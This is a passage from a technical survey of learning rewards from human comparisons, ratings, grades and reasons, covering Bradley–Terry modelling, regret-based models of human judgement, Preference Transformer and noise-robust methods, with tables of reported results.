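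The proof places a program between an ordinary learning algorithm and a person. The program starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one reference trajectory, τ₀, obtained by acting at random. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the program computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every remaining candidate. If the results are nearly equal, it returns that difference without consulting the person. Otherwise, it has the person compare τ with τ₀ many times and converts the proportion of answers that favour τ into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% in favour means a difference of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The program then discards the candidates that don't fit this estimate.

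Measuring everything relative to τ₀ is harmless, since it subtracts the same number from every trajectory's total. Each round of questions also narrows the set of candidates, so the program eventually stops asking, however long the learning algorithm continues to practise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of answers it needs is at most proportional to

d² / (α²g²)

Here d measures how complicated the set of candidate rewards is. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which no trajectory's reward can be worked out from the earlier ones. The learning algorithm can tolerate errors of up to g in the rewards, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability.

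The theorem requires the true reward to be among the candidates, the program to know the curve, and the learning algorithm to tolerate small errors. Wang and colleagues show that the conditions on the curve are necessary. If the program doesn't know the curve, 73% could mean a large difference or a small one, and the best policy may be impossible to identify. It may also be impossible to identify if people always choose the better trajectory, because their answers then show only which trajectory is better, not by how much.

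Even when the conditions hold, the number of answers needed can be very large. If total rewards never differ by more than 1, the Bradley–Terry curve has a minimum slope of 0.20. If they can differ by 5, the minimum falls to 0.0066, and the limit on the number of answers becomes almost 900 times as high. For a problem small enough to list every situation and action in a table, doubling the number of situations doubles the theorem's limit on practice but quadruples its limit on answers. These are upper limits, and a better method may need fewer answers. Wang and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer for some problems because it builds the comparisons into the learning algorithm.

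The practical systems meet few of these conditions. They seldom ask about the same pair twice, and nobody can check that a neural network can represent what a labeller wants. People may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no reward function fits their preferences. For that case, Wang and colleagues look instead for a policy that people would prefer to any other at least half the time, and find it by having two copies of the agent compete. The theorem rules out one explanation for the failures in the games, that comparisons are inherently too poor a signal. The remaining explanations are exploration, labelling mistakes and badly fitted reward models.

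### Newer comparisons with the true reward

Human labels remain uncommon in this research. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most work on robots uses synthetic labels because human ones cost too much. Where researchers have used both, the difference in performance can be small. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of the Reacher arm, and agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. Results can also vary widely from one person to another, so a single run with human labels is weak evidence. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experienced users trained agents with a new labelling tool. The agents averaged a true reward of 1,043, and the best agent scored over 2,500.

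*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per task and training each agent eight times. The agents learned *offline*, meaning from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour with no practice of their own. Every agent in the table used the same learning algorithm with a different reward. One learned reward came from *Preference Transformer*, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula. The other came from a new method that rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred clips as a group. The last column gives the step-by-step correlation between *Preference Transformer*'s reward and the true reward, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

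| Recorded data | True reward | *Preference Transformer* | New method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, practice runs | 92 | 74 | 85 | 0.04 |
| Hopper, partly expert | 81 | 90 | 80 | −0.09 |
| Walker, practice runs | 78 | 74 | 78 | 0.34 |
| Walker, partly expert | 108 | 110 | 108 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen tasks, partial | 45 | 59 | 65 | 0.22 |
| Kitchen tasks, mixed | 54 | 53 | 51 | 0.01 |

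Averaged over the six rows, the true reward scores 76, *Preference Transformer* 77 and the new method 78. The correlations between learned and true rewards suggest that an agent can score well even when its learned reward is inaccurate. On the partly expert Hopper data, a reward with almost no relation to the true one produced a higher score than the true reward did. This could be partly because rewards given at the wrong times can still add up correctly over a whole run. An offline agent also stays close to the behaviour in its recordings, so good recordings can lead to a good score even when the reward is poor. When Rajaram and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels for the partly expert Walker data, *Preference Transformer*'s reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true one, but the agent still reached 87% of the true-reward score. An agent trained on random rewards would show how much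 of these scores comes from the recordings alone.

Agents that act and explore are a harder test of a learned reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained agents by practice on eight simulated tasks with synthetic labels, running each experiment ten times. Their method adds a correction learned from comparisons to a rough reward that exists before training. On a button-pressing task, the rough reward was learned from demonstrations. Retraining it on comparisons left the agent at 20% success, while keeping it fixed and adding a learned correction brought success to 100%. As in the 2018 games, comparisons worked better with other guidance than alone.

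The strictest test with human labels is also the least favourable to learned rewards. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses the reward to score plans instead of training a policy on it. At each step, the program tries 256 short plans in the simulator, all variations on what a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour would do, and acts on an average weighted towards the highest-scoring plans. The simulator is exact and the program is the same each time, so any difference in the results comes from the reward.

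On the simulated cheetah, the copied policy alone earned a true reward of 412. Planning with the true reward raised this to 884 when the program favoured the best plans mildly, and to 980 when it favoured them strongly. With a reward learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, planning earned 480 with the mild preference and 262 with the strong one, which is less than the copied policy alone. The crowd's answers agreed with the true reward on only 73% of pairs, so poor labels may partly explain the lower rewards.

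A robot arm that planned strongly with a learned reward failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, and poor labels can't explain the failure. The reward was learned from one researcher's comparisons of 300 pairs of clips, made without knowing which clip had the higher true reward. Leaving out ties, 97.6% of the choices agreed with the true reward. The most cautious planning with the same learned reward opened the drawer every time, and the copied policy opened it in all ten attempts.

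## Should people compare, rate or explain?

The comparisons behind the failed drawer-opening plans were almost all correct, but each one recorded only which of two clips was better. A person who has watched both clips usually knows more, such as how big the difference is or what went wrong in the worse clip. Asking for this information could improve the reward model if people can supply it reliably and without taking much longer.

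### Rewarding and punishing as the agent acts

A person can rate what the agent has just done instead of comparing two clips. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that learns from such ratings while the trainer watches. To teach it Tetris, the trainer presses P to approve of a piece's placement or N to disapprove while the next piece is falling. Pressing the key several times makes the rating stronger. A training session took about 15 minutes.

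The program learns a function H(s, a), which predicts the trainer's rating of action a in situation s, and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Disapproval lowers the prediction for an action until another action's is higher, so the agent tries something new without acting at random. If the trainer presses nothing, the program doesn't change H, because the trainer may not be watching. Knox and Stone (2008) report in *TAMER* that the Tetris agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer.

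An ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards. TAMER instead chooses each action by its predicted rating, H, alone, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero, so H is not a reward function in the usual sense. Ignoring future ratings works if the trainer has already taken each action's consequences into account. For example, an underpowered car may have to reverse up one side of a valley before it can climb the other. If the reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, reversing and going forward have the same value for an agent with γ = 0. But a trainer who understands the problem approves of reversing at the right moment, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead.

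An algorithm designed for one kind of signal can fail when given the other. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy from ordinary step-by-step rewards because it ignores later rewards. Adding up a trainer's approval over time as if it were a reward is the opposite mistake, and could trap the agent in a "reward pit" like those in the Atari games.

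The exact values of H matter little, as long as it ranks the actions in each situation in the same order as the trainer would. But the trainer still needs a standard for deciding what deserves approval. Knox and Stone worried that trainers would be satisfied if the car just reached the top, so they had trainers practise driving it until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers become stricter as the agent improves, though they hadn't tested this. Comparisons avoid both problems because the person judges the two clips against each other.

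Rating individual actions live also requires a slow task. Knox and Stone found that people could do this when actions were several seconds apart, but not when there were several per second. Hopper takes 125 actions per second. For fast tasks, the program has to divide each rating among the recent actions, allowing for the trainer's reaction time.

### Exact scores against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially with the simulated robots. They present this as their experience and give no measurements.

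One experiment tested which kind of label is better for training when neither contains mistakes. In one version, a program gave the exact total of the true reward in each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. The other version used ordinary synthetic comparisons. The robot tasks used 700 labels and five training runs, and the games used 5,500 labels and three runs.

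Comparisons worked much better than exact scores on the robot tasks, even though scores contain more information (two scores determine which clip is better). The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much. Suppose two clips of a stumbling robot have totals of 1 and 3, and two clips of a running robot have totals of 100 and 110. If a reward model gives both clips in a pair the same score, its squared error is smallest when it predicts 2 for each stumble and 105 for each run. The squared errors then add up to 2 for the stumbles and 50 for the runs, so learning to distinguish the runs can reduce the error 25 times as much. But the difference between the stumbles is more useful for training an agent that still stumbles. With comparisons, the loss is 0.69 for any pair the model scores equally, whatever the true totals are, so both pairs count equally.

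In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by clipping the rewards, so the reward model in effect had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and comparisons then gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better across the games. Clipping wouldn't work for the robots, because a robot that ran at 5 metres per second would earn no more than one that crept forward.

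The advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks may therefore come as much from the squared error as from the scores themselves. A loss less sensitive to large numbers might have narrowed the gap. But the scores in this test were perfect, and real people's would have been less consistent.

### How long should a clip be?

In general, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were considerably more helpful per clip but considerably less helpful per frame. A longer clip contains more behaviour, but the reward model has to divide one answer among more steps. When they cut the clips on the robot tasks to a single step, the agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons, even though each judgement then showed exactly which step to change.

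The best clip length therefore depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of that time understanding the situation. With longer clips, the answer time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to choose the shortest clips for which this was true.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a labeller takes three seconds to compare two clips if each lasts a tenth of a second, three seconds if each lasts one second, and six if each lasts two. One-second clips are better than tenth-of-a-second clips because the answer is more useful and takes no longer to give. Two-second clips take twice as long to compare as one-second clips, so the labeller could judge two pairs of one-second clips in the same time. Those two pairs would be more useful because shorter clips are more helpful per frame.

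In the games, longer clips were often easier to compare because a single frame gives little context. A clip has to be long enough to show what the agent is trying to do, and the length needed varies with the task.

### How much better is one clip?

An ordinary comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) replaced the choice of left, right or equal with a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the clips are equally good. The program uses this answer, z, in the cross-entropy loss in place of a definite choice, so the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals z. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens when the gap between the two clips' scores is ln(z / (1 − z)). For an answer of 0.87, the best gap is about 1.9, whereas with a plain choice of the same clip, the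 loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A single graded answer can therefore convey the size of a difference, which would otherwise take many comparisons.

The experiments didn't test this idea directly, because a program generated the answers from the true reward by an odd rule. When the first clip is better, its answer is

z = 0.5 + 0.5 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the total reward of the *better* clip, and R_min and R_max are roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles of all clips. The worse clip's reward doesn't appear in the formula. If the limits are 0 and 100, a clip with a reward of 100 beats one with 99 by the maximum strength of 1, while a clip with 20 beats one with 1 by only 0.6. The answers measure how good the winner is instead of how much better it is than the loser.

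Cao and colleagues report that their agents earned more reward on simulated robot tasks than agents trained on ordinary comparisons. A rough score for the winner may therefore be useful extra information, but the result doesn't show whether people can judge the strength of their own preferences. The team also trained a simple regression model on the early answers and let it supply some of the later ones. They say this reduced the number of answers needed by up to 30% with little loss of performance.

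### Grades for a whole run

In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025), the labeller watches one complete run and grades it from 0 to K − 1. With four grades, a label can carry up to two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison, and the labeller has to watch only one run. A grade can also depend on the order of events or on how often something happened, as the double backflip requires.

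The reward model describes each run by a list of measurements, φ, and has a list of weights wᵢ for each grade i. The probability of grade i is

P(i) = exp(wᵢ · φ) / (exp(w₀ · φ) + exp(w₁ · φ) + …)

which extends the Bradley–Terry idea from two options to several. The reward for the run is its expected grade. If the probabilities of grades 0 to 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the reward is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2. The program then adds a bonus that shrinks as it collects more grades, so that the agent keeps trying runs whose value is still uncertain.

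Elahi and colleagues tested the method with four and six grades in a grid world of 64 squares, where the agent had to collect three coins and reach a goal without ending up in a danger square. The agent learned to earn high grades, which were simulated, but it learned more slowly when the researchers replaced some with random ones. They also proved that the agent's total shortfall grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof doesn't quite cover the program they tested, which used a smaller bonus and a simpler way of finding a policy.

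Each experiment used 6,000 graded runs. At five seconds per grade, a person would need more than eight hours to teach the agent to cross a very small grid. The researchers also supplied the seven measurements, including which coins the agent had collected, so the reward model didn't have to learn what mattered. They didn't test grades against comparisons, so it's unclear whether the extra information in a grade makes up for the difficulty of grading consistently.

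### Turning live ratings into comparisons

Ratings can also be converted into comparisons, as *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) does with ratings that people gave while watching an agent learn. The ratings came from an earlier study in which 50 people continuously rated agents on a scale from −1 to 1 while watching them play three visual games: Bowling for five minutes, and Find Treasure and Hide and Seek for ten minutes each. That study's method, GUIDE, trained a network to predict the ratings directly, so that the agent could keep learning after the people had left.

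Ji and Chen found that a person often gave very different ratings to moments that looked almost the same. They attribute this to changing standards, as Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009, with people first rewarding an agent for exploring and later expecting it to head for the goal. Inconsistent ratings alone can't prove this, since a careless person would also produce them.

Even if a rater's standards change, ratings given within a few seconds of each other should still be comparable. The program therefore takes ten successive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. In each pair, the moment with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 0.1, which is 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie.

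Suppose a person rates one movement 0.3 and a better one 0.6, then becomes stricter and half an hour later rates the same two movements −0.2 and 0.1. A network trained on the raw ratings receives contradictory targets, and the better movement's later rating is below the worse one's earlier rating. Converting each pair of ratings into a comparison ranks the second movement higher both times, with no extra work for the person.

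Agents trained this way on ratings from the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests beat GUIDE's in all three games. Performance fell when Ji and Chen allowed pairs from any time, and also when they removed the rule about ties. The first drop is better evidence that people's standards changed than the scattered ratings are, because carelessness alone would affect nearby pairs as much as distant ones. With ratings from all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure.

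A second version handles unreliable raters by training a separate reward model for each person and having all the models vote on every pair. If 40 of 50 models vote for one moment, the label is 0.8 instead of 1. This version did best whether it used the top 15 people or all 50. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, it beat agents trained on an expert-written reward based on distances and the area explored. In Bowling, training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the other two games.

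Voting among 50 people uses 500 minutes of human time for a ten-minute game, so its advantage over a single person's ratings isn't surprising. The comparison with pooling is fairer because both methods use the same ratings. The study didn't ask anyone to compare clips, so the results show how to get more out of live ratings, but not whether comparisons would have been a better use of that time.

### Comparing one quality at a time

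Long tasks create a different difficulty, because one attempt can be better in some ways and worse in others. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm moving toast from a tray to a plate. In one video, the arm picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Labellers asked which is better overall may choose differently each time, though they could easily say which is cleaner and which damages the toast less.

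Their method asks the labeller to watch two complete attempts side by side and pick the better one separately for each quality, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The reward model is a neural network already trained on images and text. It takes the video and the name of a quality and produces a score for that quality. The program fits these scores to the labeller's answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. The network's earlier training on text lets it treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same thing.

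The program calculates the scores of every recorded attempt and adds them to the robot's written instruction rather than combining them into a single reward. For example, it might add "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1", where 0 is average. The policy learns to reproduce each attempt from its instruction. Afterwards, a person requests good behaviour by writing high numbers in the instruction. The robot then makes new attempts for people to judge, and the process repeats.

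Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks. The table compares its success rates with those of two versions of the same method trained on overall preferences. One version had the same number of video pairs, and the other had more, to make up for getting only one answer per pair. The last column gives the results when the robot copied demonstrations and its own successful attempts.

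| Task | Separate qualities | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Copying successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Cube into a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

The version with more pairs shows that separate questions don't help merely by producing more labels. For the toast, it had 1,492 overall preferences, close to the roughly 1,477 answers the new method got from 295 pairs. For the shorts, matching the number would have cost too much, but the researchers still spent more time collecting overall preferences than separate ones. The cube task exaggerates the benefit, since there were three bowls and a policy that can't be told which one to use will often pick the wrong one. Without the cube task,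 the averages are still 73% for separate qualities and 39% for the larger set of overall preferences.

Labelling was 1.85 times faster per answer because the labeller watched each pair once and then answered about five questions on it. Each pair therefore took about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single question. The total time depends on how many pairs the robot needs.

Keeping the qualities separate also lets the robot combine them in new ways. In a simulated task, the recorded attempts included both fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow placements on the right. The new method learned to put the nut on the right peg quickly, taking 35% less time than a policy trained on the same number of overall preferences. The same policy could also use the left peg if the requested scores changed.

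The paper's title refers to free-form answers, but labellers chose the qualities themselves in only one of the four real tasks, the toast, where they came up with 41 different labels. The researchers fixed the list in advance for the other three, so most of the evidence supports asking a separate question about each quality, and much less of it supports letting people name the qualities themselves. Whoever sets the requested scores also still has to decide the final trade-off, such as whether speed or care matters more when the robot can't have both.

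### Giving reasons

A labeller can also make one overall choice and say why. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared two routes that a simulated off-road vehicle had taken around the same obstacles. They picked the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness" from a list. The data set had 350 comparisons.

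The reward model has two outputs that share a hidden layer. One predicts the reward for each step, and the other predicts which reasons the person ticked. Only the reward goes to the agent. The reasons help indirectly, because the shared layer has to represent features like clearance to predict them, and the reward output can then use those features too. During training, the agent received this learned reward as well as a hand-written one for reaching the goal safely.

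Nayak and colleagues also tried a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. This penalty requires nothing from the labeller. They tested each addition separately, giving the learned reward a weight of either 0.1 or 0.2. Three people compared the resulting routes without knowing which agent had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen by people, weight 0.1 | Chosen by people, weight 0.2 |
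|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons made a large difference to a reward model trained on choices alone. But using the penalty instead of reasons worked at least as well on all four measures, and using both raised only one measure further, by three percentage points. Reasons may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, which the penalty does without requiring people to explain their choices. The agent trained with both kept the greatest distance from obstacles, so reasons could still be useful where safety margins matter most.

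### Choosing what to ask

Comparing short clips is still the safest choice for fast movements and untrained labellers. Labellers do not need a scoring standard or quick reactions, and the method works when an overall impression is enough, such as how a backflip looks. Live ratings suit slow tasks with distinct decisions, where the trainer understands the consequences of each move and wants to see the agent improve immediately. If the ratings will train a reward model for later use, converting nearby ones into comparisons is worth trying, preferably with several raters.

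Separate comparisons have the best evidence for tasks that take minutes and have conflicting qualities. That evidence comes from a real robot and from a test that matched the number of labels in most tasks. Grading whole runs makes sense when the result depends on everything that happened, but the evidence for it comes from a small simulation. A team that wants to collect the strength of people's preferences, or their reasons, should first check whether better regularisation gives the same improvement.

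Little is known about how these methods compare per hour of human work. Comparisons worked better than exact scores in a 2017 test, but a program supplied both. Later studies mostly test one richer form of answer against a single alternative. A fairer test would have the same people spend an hour on each form for the same task, because a more informative form can still be worse if people find it tiring or use it inconsistently.

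## Do people judge behaviour the way the formula assumes?

A program that learns a reward from comparisons needs some assumption about how people arrive at their answers. The Bradley–Terry reward model assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to choose the higher total, that every moment counts equally, and that the value of a moment doesn't depend on what came before it. It also treats all labellers as if they wanted the same thing. The version that Christiano and colleagues used also allows for the same share of random answers on every question. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the program can fit the answers closely and still learn the wrong reward.

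### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car about to hit the wall swerves and escapes with a scrape. The second clip has the lower total reward because only that car has touched anything, but most people would probably say it shows better driving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to argue that people don't judge behaviour by adding up rewards. They propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, which they call regret.

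Let V(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation s by acting as well as possible, and let S be the sum of the rewards in the clip. If chance plays no part in the task,

shortfall = V(start) − (S + V(end))

The shortfall is zero if every action in the clip was the best one available, and positive otherwise. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the negative of the shortfall replaces the clip's score.

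The preferred clip can differ between the two accounts. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 point for each coin it collects on the road. Each coin can be collected only once. Arriving earns 50 points and ends the run. Driving straight there earns the highest possible score, 50 − 6 = 44 points.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible reward afterwards | Shortfall |
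|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves away from the destination, collecting three coins | 0 | 41 | 3 |
| Three moves towards the destination, no coins | −3 | 47 | 0 |

If people add up rewards, the formula gives a 95% chance that they prefer the clip with the coins, but if they judge by shortfall, there is a 95% chance that they prefer the other clip.

Knox and colleagues tested the accounts with a similar game on a grid of 100 squares, in which the van could also hit a sheep, which lost the player 50 points. People recruited online learned the rules, with points presented as dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

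Guessing would give an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The summed-reward formula had a loss of 0.62 and the shortfall formula 0.57, so they typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. The shortfall formula therefore predicts better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Some of the loss comes from ties, since each has a loss of at least 0.69. More direct evidence is that, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

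The choice of formula also affected what an agent learned. Both formulas produced a nearly perfect driver with about 180 answers or more, but the shortfall formula did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. The researchers had even collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward formula. Without that data, the summed-reward formula led to worse driving than random moves.

However, everyone in this experiment already knew the reward and could see the whole map. The shortfall account assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when a beginner watches an unfamiliar robot. The account is also harder to compute, because V depends on the reward that the program is still learning, and each change to the reward changes what the best behaviour is. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again after each change by estimating V from a set of existing policies,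 in a small task whose reward was a weighted sum of known features.

### When the wrong formula still works

The usual formula has worked well, even though people may judge by shortfall instead. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers this mismatch. A clip's shortfall is the sum of what each action loses compared with the best action. A program that fits a number to each step will therefore learn the negatives of these losses and treat them as rewards.

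In the van example without coins, a move towards the destination would get 0 and a move away would get −2, losing one point for the move and one for the move back. An agent that maximises this total drives straight to the destination, and it learns from every move instead of only when it arrives. This may be part of why people's answers helped the agent learn to overtake in Enduro.

The danger is that comparisons don't determine what constant the network adds to the reward for every step. If it adds 1.5, a move towards the destination gets 1.5 and a move away gets −0.5. Driving back and forth then earns a point every two moves for as long as the run lasts. Arriving ends the run, so the agent never arrives.

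The shortfall formula avoids this problem because adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is best, and therefore the shortfalls. If each move earned a point instead of costing one, for example, the van could do best by driving around for ever, and people would answer differently. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on shortfall always identify a reward with the right set of best policies. Summed reward gives no such guarantee if runs vary in length, people answer without noise, or clips are only one step long.

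Chance complicates both accounts. A clip of someone winning the lottery has a high total reward, although buying the ticket was a poor decision. When outcomes are random, Knox and colleagues compare the average result of each action with that of the best action, so buying a winning ticket still counts as a mistake. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how the question is worded.

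### Teaching people to fit the formula

A researcher could keep the formula and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with the delivery game. One experiment showed people each clip's summed reward or its shortfall, and their answers shifted clearly towards agreement with the number they saw. This could only be a proof of concept, because displaying either number requires already knowing the reward.

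In another experiment, groups of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities before answering. Their answers also moved towards the quantity they had learned, but fitting the formula more closely didn't guarantee a better reward. The reward learned from people trained on summed reward performed worse than the one learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to what summed reward leaves undetermined.

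They then tested whether the training carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Training on summed reward carried over but training on shortfall did not, perhaps because learning to calculate shortfalls and then learning a new game was tiring. Even so, the shortfall formula fitted *untrained* people's answers better than the summed-reward formula fitted the answers of people trained to use it. This is good evidence that judging by shortfall comes more naturally, at least in games like these.

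Changing the question takes much less effort than training people. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", people's answers moved slightly towards judging by summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. In a version of the task with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the van ended up. This unintentionally brought the answers significantly closer to judging decisions.

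Each group had only nine or ten people for these questions, but the results suggest that labelling instructions affect which formula is appropriate. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors which robot moved further to the right, which is close to asking which had the higher summed reward. The usual formula may therefore have suited their robot tasks better than it suits the delivery game.

Newer methods change the calculation instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe contrastive preference learning, which uses the shortfall account to learn a policy directly from people's answers and so avoids repeatedly recalculating the best behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) also uses no reward model. It assumes that people can foresee how the agent they are watching would continue, which is easier than knowing what a perfect agent would do.

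### Weighing moments and remembering them

A plain sum gives the instant when a robot falls over the same weight as any other instant, although the fall may be the only thing that influenced the viewer. *Preference Transformer* replaces the sum with

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the whole clip, because a viewer sees all of it before answering. Each reward depends on everything in the clip up to that step.

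Suppose a robot takes three good steps with a reward of 1 each and then falls, for a reward of −2. The rewards add up to 1, so people should prefer this clip to one in which the robot stands still for a reward of 0. But if the fall has a weight of 0.7 and each good step 0.1, the score is 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1, and people should prefer the clip in which the robot stands still.

A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, computes both the weights and the rewards. The weights only help to explain people's answers. The agent receives the unweighted reward for each step, which the transformer calculates from the last 100 steps.

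In the hardest test, Ant, the four-legged robot, had to find its way through a maze. The agents learned from recorded runs without practising. The researchers labelled the clips themselves, making 100 comparisons for each medium maze data set and 1,000 for each large one. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and each result is the average of eight training runs.

| Recorded data | Standard model | Memory, equal weights | *Preference Transformer* | Task reward |
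|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, chosen goals | 31 | 63 | 70 | 74 |
| Medium maze, random goals | 19 | 20 | 65 | 68 |
| Large maze, chosen goals | 24 | 14 | 42 | 49 |
| Large maze, random goals | 6 | 0 | 20 | 44 |
| Average | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |

Memory without weights helped in only one of the four cases. The rest of the improvement could come from the weights, the newer type of network, or both, because the model with equal weights also used an older type of network.

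It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from modelling people better. With synthetic labels, which follow a plain sum exactly, *Preference Transformer* averaged 50 in the mazes and the standard model 26. Most of its advantage there must therefore have another source, and the researchers suggest that a reward with access to the robot's recent history gives the agent better guidance. The results for Hopper and Walker are better evidence about human judgement. Replacing synthetic labels with human ones lowered the standard model's average from 80 to 62, while *Preference Transformer*'s rose from 80 to 84. (Some of the Hopper scores varied widely between runs.)

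The double backflip, which a reward without memory failed to teach, is the simplest case for memory. Hopper can be in the same position and moving at the same speed halfway through its first turn and halfway through its second. A reward without memory has to score both moments equally, so it can't favour another turn after the first and a landing after the second. Hopper first explored by itself for 10,000 steps. The researchers then gave 300 comparisons in three rounds of 100, after which Hopper could turn twice in a single jump. As with the single backflip, the evidence is a video.

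In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) still describe the simpler network, which has no memory, as the standard design. They use it themselves, though they say that *Preference Transformer* would also work with their method. The 2025 method that rewards resemblance to preferred clips has a different design but scored about the same on the tasks described earlier.

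### Mistaken answers

Christiano and colleagues assume the same rate of random answers for every person and task. Real error rates vary, because some labellers are careless and some tasks are confusing. Short clips of Q\*bert, for example, seem to have confused labellers.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, developed a method for learning from answers that contain many mistakes. The program starts with all the reward functions its network can represent, and each answer rules out those that predict the opposite choice. The reward the person has in mind remains as long as every answer is correct, but a single mistake rules it out for good.

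The program therefore collects answers in batches of ten and allows for some mistakes in each batch. With a 20% allowance, it keeps every reward function that matches at least eight of the ten answers. It can't list all these functions, so it represents them with 16 networks. It selects pairs of clips on which the networks disagree for its next questions, and uses the networks' average as the reward.

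The table shows the true reward each robot earned on three simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. The usual method is *PEBBLE*'s reward learning.

| Task | With the true reward | Usual method, no mistakes | Usual method, 30% mistakes | New method, no mistakes | New method, 30% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 149 | 143 | 43 | 138 | 111 |
| Two-legged walking | 473 | 444 | 277 | 459 | 417 |
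| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 107 | 69 | 135 | 107 |

With a 30% mistake rate, the new method earned 51% to 88% of what planning with the true reward earned, compared with 29% to 59% for the usual method.

These mistakes were easier to handle than real ones. A program supplied the answers and reversed a random selection in each batch, and Xie and colleagues set the allowance to the true error rate, which nobody would know for a real labeller. A test on the walking task suggests that guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. When 20% of the answers were wrong, an allowance of 30% did little harm, but an allowance of zero made the results much worse.

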